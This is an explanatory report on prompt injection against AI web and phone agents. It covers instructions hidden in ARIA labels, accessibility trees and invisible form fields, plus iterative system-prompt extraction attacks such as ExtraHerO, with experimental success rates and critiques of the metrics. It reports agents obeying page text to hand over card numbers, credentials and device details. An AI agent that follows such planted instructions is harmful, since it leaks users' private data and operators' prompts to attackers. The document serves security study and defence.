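# How web page content can make AI web agents reveal their system prompts and data

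## How web agents read pages and what their context holds

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser, where it reads pages and clicks, types or navigates for a user. People use web agents to compare prices, fill in forms, book appointments and shop. The model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot press a button by itself. Software called the harness converts each page into input for the model and the model's output into browser actions.

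At every step, the harness gives the model text and images, known as the context. The context holds the current web page, which a stranger wrote, and material that the stranger should not see, including the user's request, personal details and the system prompt. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users and websites normally do not see. Someone can write instructions into a page to try to make the agent reveal this material. Security specialists class this technique as prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

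### From a request to a purchase

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a harness into four stages. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy a $25 gift card and have the shop email it to the user's sister.

In the first stage, goal interpretation, the harness turns that sentence into a task the software can track, with an item, an amount, a recipient and perhaps a limit the user didn't state, such as spending no more than $25. Some harnesses skip this stage and forward the sentence unchanged. In the next stage, webpage perception, the browser opens the shop's site and the harness collects a description of the page. During planning, the model receives the goal and the description and picks one or more actions, such as choosing the $25 option from a menu. In the action stage, the harness finds the matching element on the page and clicks it. The harness then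 reads the changed page, and the loop continues through the basket, address form and payment page until the order goes through or the agent gives up.

An attacker who controls only a web page can first influence the agent when it reads that page. The model receives whatever the harness collects, which can include hidden or off-screen text, rather than the page as a person sees it. Two agents built on the same model may therefore receive quite different content from the same page. Wu and colleagues found that the harness and the model both affect how often attacks succeed.

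### One button in four forms

Harnesses deliver pages to the model in four common forms. Raw HTML is the page's source, including comments, metadata and hidden elements. Extracted text keeps the words and drops most of the markup. The accessibility tree is a structured summary that the browser builds for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Each entry gives an element's role (such as button, link or text field), name and state. A screenshot is a picture of the page as displayed.

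An element's name in an accessibility tree can come from an ARIA label. ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is a set of HTML attributes for assistive software, and its label attribute names an element without displaying anything on the page. For example, a shop with six gift cards may show six buttons that all read "Buy". A blind customer who jumps from button to button would hear the same word six times, so the developer gives each button its own label, such as "Buy 25-dollar gift card".

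| Form of the page | What the model receives for this button | What the form drops |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | The word "Buy", the label, the element's type, and code for its style and behaviour | The finished look, which the browser works out from the code |
| Extracted text | The word "Buy" | The label, and often the fact that this is a button |
| Accessibility tree | A button named "Buy 25-dollar gift card" | The colour and size, and the word "Buy", which the label replaces |
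| Screenshot | A green button reading "Buy", in its place on the page | The label |

These are the usual cases. Some text extractors keep labels too, and some harnesses send a screenshot together with the tree.

What the user sees of this button and what the agent reads differ most in the accessibility tree. The label replaces the visible word as the button's name, and the browser does not check that the two match, so an agent that uses the tree acts on wording the user cannot see. Developers accept this because the tree is compact and names nearly everything the agent can operate, while the source of a commercial page can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. Wu and colleagues surveyed 68 open-source projects and found that 67.7% encoded pages as structured text and 39.8% used screenshots or rendered layouts, with some doing both. A screenshot omits the label, but an attacker can also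 put text in plain view or inside an image.

### What shares the context with the page

By the time the agent reaches the checkout, the shop's page is one item among several in the context:

- the system prompt, which might list sites to avoid and require the user's confirmation before any payment;
- tool descriptions, which set out the available actions (click, type, open an address) and the details that each one needs;
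- the user's request, with whatever it gives away about the user;
- embedded data, meaning information other than instructions: the sister's email address, a saved card number or password, text from pages that the agent read earlier;
- the action history, a record of previous clicks and typed text and their results.

Everything in a web agent's context reaches the model as one sequence. Developers of chat-style models label each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these labels are conventions and create no separation inside the model. A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate slots, so that the name stays a name whatever characters it contains. A language model has no second slot, so the marker that opens a system message is part of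 the same sequence as everything else. The model has to learn from training examples that text after this marker should outrank text after the others.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with showing in 2024 that models trained to respect a ranking of instructions resist attacks better. But models learn this ranking through training, so they can fail to apply it in cases the training did not anticipate. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also cite later research that traces prompt injection to role confusion, in which a model infers who wrote a passage from how it sounds, whatever its label. Page text that sounds like an operator can then gain an operator's authority. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and attributed every attack at the level of tool use to a single cause, "principal trust inversion",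 which roughly means that an outsider's text gets the standing of the people the agent works for. One person did all the coding for that survey, so finding a single cause for all these attacks deserves some caution.

An agent must follow some of the instructions on a page to complete its task, so developers cannot solve the problem by having the model ignore all of them. To buy the card, for example, the agent must follow the instruction to enter the recipient's email address in the checkout form. The model has to decide for each request whether the user's task requires it.

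### Who can plant text

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as a class of attacks that lead a model to follow instructions in untrusted outside content, which the application feeds into the model during normal operation. The attacker in direct prompt injection is the model's user, whereas the user in an indirect attack is innocent and may be the victim.

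Attackers differ in how much of a page they control. The owner of the gift card shop controls everything: visible text, ARIA labels, metadata and the headers that the server sends before the page. A customer who leaves a review controls only the review's text, and most sites strip out any markup, so the customer usually can't add labels. An advertiser fills a frame inside someone else's page, so the advertiser's text matters only if the harness reads embedded frames. The supplier of a compromised library, which is ready-made code that many sites load, has nearly as much control as the owner. The library's script runs as part of the page, so it can rewrite any label and read what the agent types, possibly without the owner's knowledge.

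Khodayari and colleagues searched for instructions to machines in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed 12,075 injections. Site operators had written 80.6% of them, contributors such as people posting job advertisements 17.6%, and people leaving comments and similar posts 1.8%. Many of these writers wanted to protect their content from automated readers or to detect bots, so the shares are weak evidence of who would try to steal data. Common Crawl also stores pages without running their scripts, so the count would mostly exclude text that an advertising network or a code library inserts afterwards.

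### What can leak, and by what route

A leaked system prompt reveals the operator's rules and wording, and sometimes the names of its internal tools. A leaked user request may be harmless, such as a search for a sister's present, or sensitive, such as a search for a divorce lawyer or a clinic. Embedded data, such as a password, can do the most immediate damage because anyone who obtains it can use it.

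The material is useful to an attacker only if it also leaves the context and reaches somewhere the attacker can read it. The agent's written answer normally goes to the user, so a secret in that answer helps an outside attacker only if the agent posts it publicly or the attacker can read the conversation. If the agent types the secret into a form, the site's owner receives it when the agent submits the form, and scripts on the page can often read it sooner. A web request can also leak data, because the address a browser opens can carry data to the server. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel led Slack's AI assistant to leak data from private channels through a link.

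These distinctions affect how to read any attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was reached. The same agent would score differently depending on whether the experimenter counts a success when the model repeats its whole system prompt, when it paraphrases one line of it, or only when a password arrives at a server the experimenter controls. A low rate can also mislead, because an agent that cannot fill in a form leaks nothing through it. Wu and colleagues therefore credit a defence only where the agent could complete the same steps with the attack removed.

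### Whether a system prompt is a secret

Nobody disputes that passwords and card numbers are confidential. People do disagree about the system prompt.

Many operators treat the system prompt as intellectual property. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) called prompts the "secret sauce" of products such as ChatGPT and said most companies guard them closely. *Module 7*, a lesson on prompt leakage from the security company F5, compares the impact of a leak to that of disclosing sensitive source code. The comparison is partly apt because two companies can use the same model, and the prompt may then hold much of what sets their products apart.

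In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP advises developers not to rely on a system prompt staying secret and not to use it as a security control. It argues that when a prompt leaks, the real fault is usually an earlier design decision, such as storing a database password in the prompt or relying on a language model, which an attacker can manipulate, to ensure that only administrators change records. OWASP adds that an attacker who never sees the prompt can still work out most of its rules by using the product and observing what it refuses.

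OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list on August 3, 2026, and widened the entry. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the entry is now titled "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the end user does not see. OWASP now asks developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. Invicti says the entry treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective, with severity ranging from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives an example close to the case of a web agent, in which an attacker obtains only the tool descriptions, which contain no passwords, and learns from them which actions to target with the next injection.

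The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can regret losing its prompt to a competitor and still build its product so that the loss doesn't endanger users. OWASP's advice is the sounder basis for engineering, since prompts do leak. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of prompts extracted from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. But OWASP's own examples support part of the operators' case, since an attacker benefits from reading a bank's prompt that states a daily transfer limit, or a prompt that spells out what the model must refuse.

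Some companies publish their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as doing so, and found no such transparency for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised Anthropic on this point again in July. xAI's record is less clear. It says it leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of its model Grok, but in 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for antisemitic output did not appear in its published prompts. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products.

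According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models. It uses this version in some chats with web search turned off, and it does not publish the versions for chats with web search turned on.

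## Experiments with instructions placed in labels and accessibility attributes

Early research on instructions in ARIA labels tested attacks that steal users' personal details rather than system prompts. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) added fields to copies of real web pages and measured how often a web agent typed a user's details into them. They use the name Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) for planting instructions in the page elements that an agent acts on.

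### Typing into the wrong field

The attacker in this experiment controls a website's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a compromised library, but doesn't know what any user has asked for. The attacker can still guess that agents on the gift card page will enter a recipient's email address, and so adds a second, transparent field and an instruction that steers the agent towards it. A script sends whatever the agent types there to the attacker, and the agent continues the purchase.

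The target was SeeAct, a web agent that chooses each action in two stages. During action generation, the model looks at a screenshot and describes the next action, such as typing the sister's address into the email field. During action grounding, the model receives the screenshot, its own description and the page's HTML, and picks the element to act on. An ARIA label or a transparent field doesn't show in the screenshot, so it can influence only action grounding.

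Liao and colleagues drew their tests from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. They picked out steps that involve personal information, checked them by hand and kept 177, each with a saved copy of the page. They ran SeeAct with OpenAI's GPT-4V and with two open LLaVA models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the added field and the text it typed there matched the correct detail almost exactly.

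The researchers put the instruction in the text or ARIA label of an added form, or in an attribute of a copied field. The copy had the same style and name as the original field and differed only in the attribute that held the instruction. The table gives success rates averaged over eight positions on the page.

| Model in SeeAct | Text in an added form | ARIA label on an added form | Attribute on a copied field | Correct steps with no attack |
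|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45% | 44% | 38% | 78% |
| LLaVA, 72 billion | 35% | 22% | 18% | 55% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 11% | 6% | 5% | 10% |

With GPT-4V, an instruction in an ARIA label worked almost as often as the same instruction in form text. With the open models, it worked between half and two thirds as often.

Position affected success more than the choice between text and label. The highest rate in the experiment, 70%, came from a copy of the real field placed directly above it, with GPT-4V as the model. The same copy succeeded 25% of the time directly below the real field and 4% at the bottom of the page. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model encounters the upper field first and tends to choose it. ARIA labels on added forms depended less on position, succeeding 55% of the time directly above the real field, 40% directly below it and 18% at the bottom of the page.

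Liao and colleagues concluded that more capable models are also more vulnerable. Their figures are consistent with that conclusion, but the smallest model may have leaked little because it performed poorly in general. It completed only 10% of the steps even when there was no attack.

The researchers also tried three system prompts that warned the model about prompt injection and told it to rely on what the screenshot showed, but success rates hardly changed. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because the planted instruction reads like ordinary guidance on a form and the model has no clear idea of what a normal website contains. SeeAct's design may also have contributed, since the model still had to choose from HTML elements that included the added field. The leaks rarely disturbed the agent's next step, and a standard malware scanner flagged none of the pages.

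### Why invisible text never obtained the whole request

Liao and colleagues also tried to obtain the user's entire request. A request can reveal much more than a single form field, including details such as the dates and destination of a trip. Older attacks on web forms can't obtain the request because the user gives it to the agent and never types it into the page.

Invisible elements never obtained the full request in the tests, with any model or at any position. The agent sometimes selected the added field, but it then typed the name or address that the step called for, because the model had already chosen that value during action generation, when it was shown only a normal-looking screenshot.

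The researchers then raised the opacity of the added element from zero to 20%, which made its text faintly visible in the screenshot. They used form text for this test because ARIA labels don't appear in screenshots at any opacity, so the results don't apply to accessibility attributes. GPT-4V typed out the full request in up to 16% of tests, depending on the element's position. The two LLaVA models stayed at zero. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4V reading text in images better and following instructions more readily.

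An attribute can affect a decision only if the harness passes it to the stage that makes the decision. In SeeAct, a label could change where the agent typed but not what it typed. SeeAct's developers hadn't designed this limit as a protection, and a harness that gives its planner the accessibility tree lacks that protection. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, for example, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used machine-optimised text to take login credentials from an agent that reads pages through the accessibility tree.

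### Hidden text on Android phones

Phone agents offer a direct test of what happens when hidden text reaches the planner. Android builds an accessibility tree for each screen, much as a browser does for a page, and many phone agents read this tree first and supplement it with screenshots. In *Not an A11y* ("A11y" is a common abbreviation of "accessibility"), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on Samsung phones. They ran each agent with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, for 420 trials in total.

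The researchers planted instructions in nine places, including notifications, calendar entries and contact details. In eight of them, they instructed the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. The build number, which identifies the installed version of the phone's software, is harmless but was unrelated to the user's request. In one of these eight tests, the user asked the agent to open and summarise an app made for the experiment. The app showed ordinary text on the screen and held the instruction only in the accessibility tree.

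| Where the instruction stood | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Shopping list in a notes app | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |

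Hidden text did about as well as the web page in MobileRun. It did better than the notification in three of the four combinations and equally well in the fourth, Mobile-Use with Gemma 4. Deivasigamani and colleagues list the same sample wording for the hidden text and the notification, so the wording probably didn't cause the difference. The user's tasks differed between the tests and could have caused it.

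Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 was the most resistant combination. It completed the attack only when the instructions were in the hidden text or the web page, two of the eight places tested. It sometimes began the attack without finishing it. With the hidden text, it took at least one step towards revealing the number in four of five trials and revealed it in two.

Adding screenshots to MobileRun's input made little difference to how often the hidden instructions worked, although a screenshot gives the model a way to detect that an instruction isn't on the screen. When MobileRun acted directly on what it read, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% with Gemma 4 and 60% with Qwen3.6. When it planned first, the rate rose from 80% to 100% with Gemma 4 and fell from 80% to 60% with Qwen3.6. Each figure comes from five trials, so a 20-point change is a single trial. The screenshot protected SeeAct's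 users because it was the model's only view of the page when it generated the text to type. MobileRun's model also receives the accessibility tree, which contains the hidden instruction.

The ninth place the researchers altered was a guide to using a particular app, which MobileRun passes directly to its planner. The agent followed the planted instruction in all 20 trials. The requested task was different here, so the rate isn't strictly comparable with the others, but it fits the pattern from SeeAct that text has the most effect where the agent makes its decisions.

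The study has several weaknesses as a measure of leaks. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the build number appeared in the agent's responses or logs, even if it never reached an attacker. They also labelled every trial by hand, and they warn that settings pages left open by one trial may have made the next one easier.

### Labels that reached the model and did nothing

In an experiment reported in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) found that instructions placed in labels had no effect. They made 141 simple web pages, such as blogs, product lists and privacy policies, and a copy of each with a hidden instruction. For each copy, they chose one of eight hiding places at random. They gave the full HTML and the visible text of each page to two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They then read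 the summaries to see whether the instruction had changed them, for instance by giving them a comic voice.

Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16%). The successes came from four of the eight hiding places:

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the page's metadata | 17 | 6 |
| Comments in the source | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
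| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

These rows account for every success, so instructions in ARIA labels and alt text (the written description of an image that screen readers read aloud) never worked on either model. If the random choice spread the hiding places evenly, each was used on about 18 pages, which is enough to suggest a real difference between these two places and the metadata description.

The labels were in the HTML that both models received, so the harness can't explain the result, but the task may. An agent filling in a form has to work out what each field is for, and it can use the labels to do so. A model summarising a blog has little reason to use a button's name, whereas a description of the page in its metadata is directly relevant to the summary. Verma and Yadav didn't test this explanation, and their models took no actions and held no secrets. Still, the result is evidence against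 the idea that all text in the context is equally dangerous. Khodayari and colleagues also found instructions in alt text on live websites.

### Separating defence from incompetence

An agent can look secure because it is too weak to carry out an attack's instructions, as with the LLaVA model in SeeAct. Wu and colleagues designed their comparison of harnesses to account for this. Their test suite, WebTrap Farm, contains 505 attack tasks, each with a harmless counterpart that needs the same skills. For example, if a page tries to trick the agent into downloading a file, the user in the counterpart simply asks for the download. Wu and colleagues count a failed attack as a defence only if the agent completes the counterpart, and otherwise leave the task out.

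Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that the agent lacks the skill to carry out. If an agent faces 100 attacks, carries out 20, resists 40 and lacks the skill for the other 40, a plain count gives an attack success rate of 20%, while their method divides 20 by 60 and gives 33%. The correction affects some harnesses more than others. Agent-E, an open-source harness, showed enough skill on 61% of tasks for its results to count, compared with 85% for Skyvern 2.0, so a plain count would have made Agent-E look safer than it is.

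The tasks cover three kinds of attack. In 158 tasks, the page contains a prompt injection, and many of these pages come from the EIA experiment. In 187, the page's design misleads the agent, for example with a pop-up or an unnecessary form field. In the remaining 160, the user asks the agent to do something harmful, which is unrelated to leaks through web pages. Wu and colleagues ran six open-source harnesses with seven models each, and two commercial agents with their own models. Scripts in the test pages recorded what each agent clicked and submitted, so the researchers could score all the agents the same way.

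| Harness or product | Prompt injection | Deceptive design | All attacks, including harmful user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| Browser Use (vision) | 40.6% | 36.2% | 34.1% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Browser Use (text) | 35.4% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% | 21.8% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
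| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% | 15.1% |

Across the open-source harnesses, 32.55% of all attacks and 33.54% of prompt injections succeeded. The attacks from web pages have three goals: making the agent disclose sensitive information (such as a card number typed into a form), download a suspicious file, or grant a permission (such as camera access). Only the first goal involves disclosure, and it accounts for about a third of the injection tasks. The published rates combine all three goals, so they don't measure how often agents leaked information.

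The rates also combine six placements: visible form text, invisible form text, ARIA attributes, web addresses shown on the page, hidden link targets, and long passages of otherwise harmless text. Wu and colleagues spread the tasks about evenly, with roughly 26 per placement, but they don't report success by placement. Their experiment can't show whether an ARIA label is more or less dangerous than visible text. The comparison in SeeAct remains the most direct evidence on that question, although its models are now old.

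For prompt injection, the choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. Average success ranged from 8% to 49% between harnesses, but only from 28% to 38% between models. With GPT-4o as the model, Agent-E resisted 84% of all attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. How often a model refused harmful requests from users did not reliably predict how well it resisted injections. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 3% of those requests, yet 36% of the injections in web pages succeeded against it.

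The commercial agents did better than most of the open-source harnesses, although Skyvern 1.0 had a lower prompt injection rate than either commercial agent. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Computer Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash, neither of which is its maker's most capable model. Each commercial agent ran with only one model, so the results can't separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

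### How much the instruction adds

As a baseline, Wu and colleagues included injection tasks with no injected instruction, in which the page only gave the agent an opportunity to do something unsafe, such as a field for a credit card number on a page for choosing courses. SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these tasks, compared with 49.4% of the tasks that contained an instruction. Based on the logs, the researchers suggest that an obvious instruction can make the model more cautious, while it treats an unexplained field as part of the task. In *AI, Fill This Form*, Santos, Terada and colleagues likewise obtained all the data they sought from hidden fields with no instruction in 19% to 64% of tests, depending on the model.

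This casts some doubt on the EIA results. The main comparison did not test an added field without an instruction, so much of the 70% success rate may be due to the copied field itself, and the label's contribution is unknown. A defence that looks only for suspicious wording in labels would miss leaks caused by the field alone.

### What stopped the attacks

Wu and colleagues used the harnesses' logs to work out where each failed attack stopped. For each stage of the harness, they calculated what share of the attacks that reached it ended there. They then changed individual parts of the harnesses and ran them again on 100 attacks from web pages, using GPT-4o as the model throughout.

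Agent-E stopped 79% of attacks from web pages while reading the page, compared with between 10% and 19% for the other five harnesses. Agent-E extracts only the text and elements that seem relevant to the task, and its model can flag anything suspicious in the result. When the researchers removed the filter and gave the model every element on the page, the share of attacks that Agent-E stopped while reading fell from 56.9% to 50.7%. This drop of about five tasks out of some seventy is weak evidence that the filter helps, and is much too small to explain Agent-E's lead over the other harnesses.

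There is better evidence that keeping the user's goal in view helps agents stop attacks. Skyvern 1.0 repeatedly reminds its planner of the user's request, and it stopped 78% of the remaining attacks during planning. In the smaller test, removing the reminder cut this share from 70.7% to 54.1%. In Agent-E, one component summarised the task and the page for another, so an instruction from the page could enter the summary and become a step in the plan. When Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E's planner the user's original words to check against, the share of attacks that it stopped rose from 19.4% to 43.6%.

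The harnesses stopped almost no attacks at the last stage, when they carry out the action. The four that follow fixed rules at this stage stopped none, and the two that consult a model stopped less than 5%. By this point an attack has become an ordinary click or a few typed characters, which are hard to distinguish from the rest of the task.

Reminders can also lose their effect during a task. In one test of deceptive design, Skyvern 1.0 had to fill in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. The harness had written a rule against giving out sensitive information into the goal, and at first the agent refused to enter the number. It then failed to notice that the application had gone through, and kept filling in the form. Over several attempts, with the rule still in its context, the model called the field unsafe, then irrelevant, and finally treated it as necessary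 and entered the number.

### The missing test for system prompts

These experiments measured leaks and actions involving, for example, card numbers typed into forms and a phone's build number. None tried to obtain a system prompt, and no published test appears to have tried to do so through an accessibility attribute.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing instructions placed in labels and accessibility attributes. It collects 38,675 attacked pages, most of them based on injections that a working browser agent had met on live websites, and 1,181 of these pages seek the system prompt. Each page is supplied as an accessibility tree, HTML, simplified text and a screenshot. However, a page was kept only if the injected text appeared in all four forms, so an instruction that exists only in an ARIA label should have been excluded.

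*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports, in a discussion of the open-source agents Browser Use and Agent-E, that ordinary text in a post on a public text-sharing site caused system prompt leakage. Whether a label could do the same probably depends on the harness. Invisible elements never made SeeAct type out the user's whole request, and reciting a system prompt is a similar departure from the user's task. On Android, however, text that appeared only in the accessibility tree made agents abandon a summary and look for a build number in another app. A web agent that plans from the accessibility tree could plausibly reveal its system prompt too, but a model may be less likely to reveal its instructions than a build number.

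## Experiments that extract system prompts from agents

Visible text on a web page can lead an agent to reveal parts of its system prompt. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), Li, Lin and colleagues tested two web agents (Browser Use and SeeAct), two phone agents (MobileAgent and AppAgent) and two desktop agents (Agent-S and UFO). All six ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

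Li and colleagues built pages that showed a visible request and a text field. The agent read the request from the screen and typed its answer into the field. An automated attacker, which they call ExtraHerO, read the answer and refined its next request. When an agent refused or stopped, the attacker continued in a new session. The request text appears in the screenshots SeeAct uses to plan, unlike the invisible elements in the EIA experiment.

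These conditions favour the attacker. The owner of a real website would need the same agent to stay on the page, or return to it, for repeated exchanges. Li and colleagues also don't describe giving the agent a user's task that competed with the page's requests. Their results indicate what an agent can reveal under sustained questioning, but are weak evidence of how often a single visit to a hostile page would cause a leak.

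### Why agents are harder targets than chatbots

Li and colleagues use one formula to describe what an outsider can observe:

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the input, θ (theta) is the system prompt, and LLM(x | θ) is everything the model writes in response to x with θ in its context. The function f is the software that turns this output into y, the part an outsider sees. In a simple chatbot, f changes nothing and the user reads whatever the model wrote. In an agent, f discards most of the output. For example, when an agent buys the gift card, the model may write a paragraph about the user's budget and the operator's rules before it names an action. But the shop's website registers only a click on the $25 option, which agents with very different system prompts could also produce.

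Agents also tend to have longer prompts, because the operator has to describe the tools, the output format, the order of work and the safety rules. To measure the effect of length and structure, Li and colleagues ran an older attack on chatbots with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts gave the model a role in about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The most complex came from commercial services, and some were about 4,000 tokens long. As complexity rose, the recovered text matched the original less closely. The older attack also did worse in a separate test, in which a script deleted the model's reasoning and the record of its tool calls and passed on only the final answer.

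Some systems divide the work between several agents and show outsiders only what the last one produces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express the difficulty as a product of three probabilities:

P(extraction) = P(the request reaches the agent) × P(the agent reveals its prompt) × P(the revealed text survives to the final output)

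Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 87% for extracting system prompts and task instructions. If each step worked 90% of the time, the whole attack would work only about 73% of the time. They tested mostly on 810 applications they had generated themselves, and they attacked through the public interface as ordinary users would, so the rate doesn't carry over to text in a web page. The result still suggests that hiding the messages between agents gives an operator limited protection.

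Li and colleagues' test pages exposed part of what f normally hides, because the agent could type whole paragraphs into the text field. An operator can't easily remove this ability, since web agents need it to fill in forms.

### Recovering wording and recovering function

An attacker might recover a prompt's exact words, the behaviour it produces, or just enough detail to plan another attack. Li and colleagues measure these separately, writing θ′ for the text that the attacker recovers:

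- Fidelity is Sim(θ, θ′), the similarity between the original prompt and the recovered text.
- Functionality is Sim(y<sub>θ</sub>, y<sub>θ′</sub>), the similarity between the system's outputs under the two prompts when the user's request is the same.
- Usefulness for further attacks, which they call adversarial utility, is ASR<sub>θ′</sub> − ASR<sub>without</sub>. ASR is the attack success rate, so this is how much more often another attack succeeds when it uses the recovered text.

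Whether an attacker needs the exact wording depends on the secret. A password with one wrong character is useless, but a competitor who wants to copy a product only needs rules that work the same way.

Fidelity is the hardest of the three to interpret, because two texts can share most of their words and mean opposite things. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction telling an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise the scheduled events. They compare it with a text that tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks, and with another, laid out as a structured list of fields, that tells the agent to retrieve future appointments from the calendar and give a short overview.

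| Text compared with the original | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning, nearly the same words | 59.11 | 84.00 | 93.79 | 96.72 |
| Same meaning, different words | 2.54 | 27.27 | 25.30 | 86.53 |

All four scores are out of 100. BLEU, which researchers developed to grade machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The text with the opposite meaning inserts a refusal before each task but keeps almost every run, so it scores 59.11. The faithful paraphrase replaces "upcoming meetings" with "future appointments" and scores 2.54. An operator who relied on BLEU would conclude that the paraphrase had leaked almost nothing.

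Li and colleagues put more weight on two other measures of fidelity. For sentence similarity, a model converts the original prompt and the recovered text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score reflects how close the two lists are. Structural keyword recall is the share of important terms in the original prompt that also appear in the recovered text. A language model picks out these terms, such as the system's role, the names of its tools and its restrictions.

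Either measure could miss a reversal of meaning. The calendar text with the opposite meaning, for example, still mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary. Li and colleagues don't report either score for the calendar texts.

Another example from the same paper shows how sentence similarity can mislead. The target was a warehouse chatbot whose prompt listed three tools, for checking stock, predicting demand and reordering, and included an instruction to predict demand whenever fewer than ten units remained. ExtraHerO recovered all three tools, the threshold and the order of the steps, with a similarity of 85.24 and a keyword recall of 100. An older attack obtained only a blank stock report, with the fields marked as not available and a request for a product number. The report contained none of the rules, yet its similarity was 82.91. Its keyword recall was 42.85, so that measure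 separated the two texts much better.

Keyword recall has a weakness too, because it doesn't penalise invented content. ExtraHerO's version of the warehouse prompt also told the chatbot to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which aren't in the original. An attacker who can't see the original has no direct way to tell such additions from genuine rules.

### What the attacker recovered from six agents

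ExtraHerO achieved the highest sentence similarity on every agent, but the share of keywords it recovered ranged from 4% to 77%.

| Agent | Similarity, plain request | Similarity, ExtraHerO | Keyword recall, ExtraHerO | Best keyword recall, older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use (web) | 54.22 | 86.19 | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| SeeAct (web) | 55.68 | 77.98 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| MobileAgent (phone) | 59.36 | 82.49 | 76.92 | 0.00 |
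| AppAgent (phone) | 52.60 | 82.50 | 33.33 | 6.67 |
| Agent-S (desktop) | 62.86 | 86.80 | 34.62 | 8.70 |
| UFO (desktop) | 56.23 | 79.32 | 17.07 | 3.33 |

A plain request for the prompt recovered no keywords from any of the six agents, yet its similarity scores were between 52.60 and 62.86. A score in the fifties can therefore mean that nothing leaked. In the example that Li and colleagues print, AppAgent responded to a plain request by typing only the attacker's own instruction back into the field. A similarity of 86.19 for Browser Use doesn't mean that the attacker obtained 86% of the prompt, because a response that leaks nothing can score more than half as high.

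On Browser Use, one of the older methods had the same keyword recall as ExtraHerO, 26.67, but a similarity of only 68.96. ExtraHerO's text was closer to the agent's prompt in overall meaning, but by this measure it contained no more of the prompt's distinctive terms. A general description of a browser agent would share much of its meaning with any browser agent's prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

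SeeAct's score of 4.00 would correspond to one keyword out of 25. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to SeeAct's very long tool descriptions, which a compact reconstruction can't cover. They argue that ExtraHerO still captured the core logic. The similarity score only weakly supports this, because a blank report scored well on the warehouse prompt.

Keyword recall can also understate a leak. The text that ExtraHerO obtained from AppAgent scored only 33.33, but it lists the actions for tapping, typing, long-pressing and swiping, with the details each one needs. That list could be very useful to someone building a copy of AppAgent.

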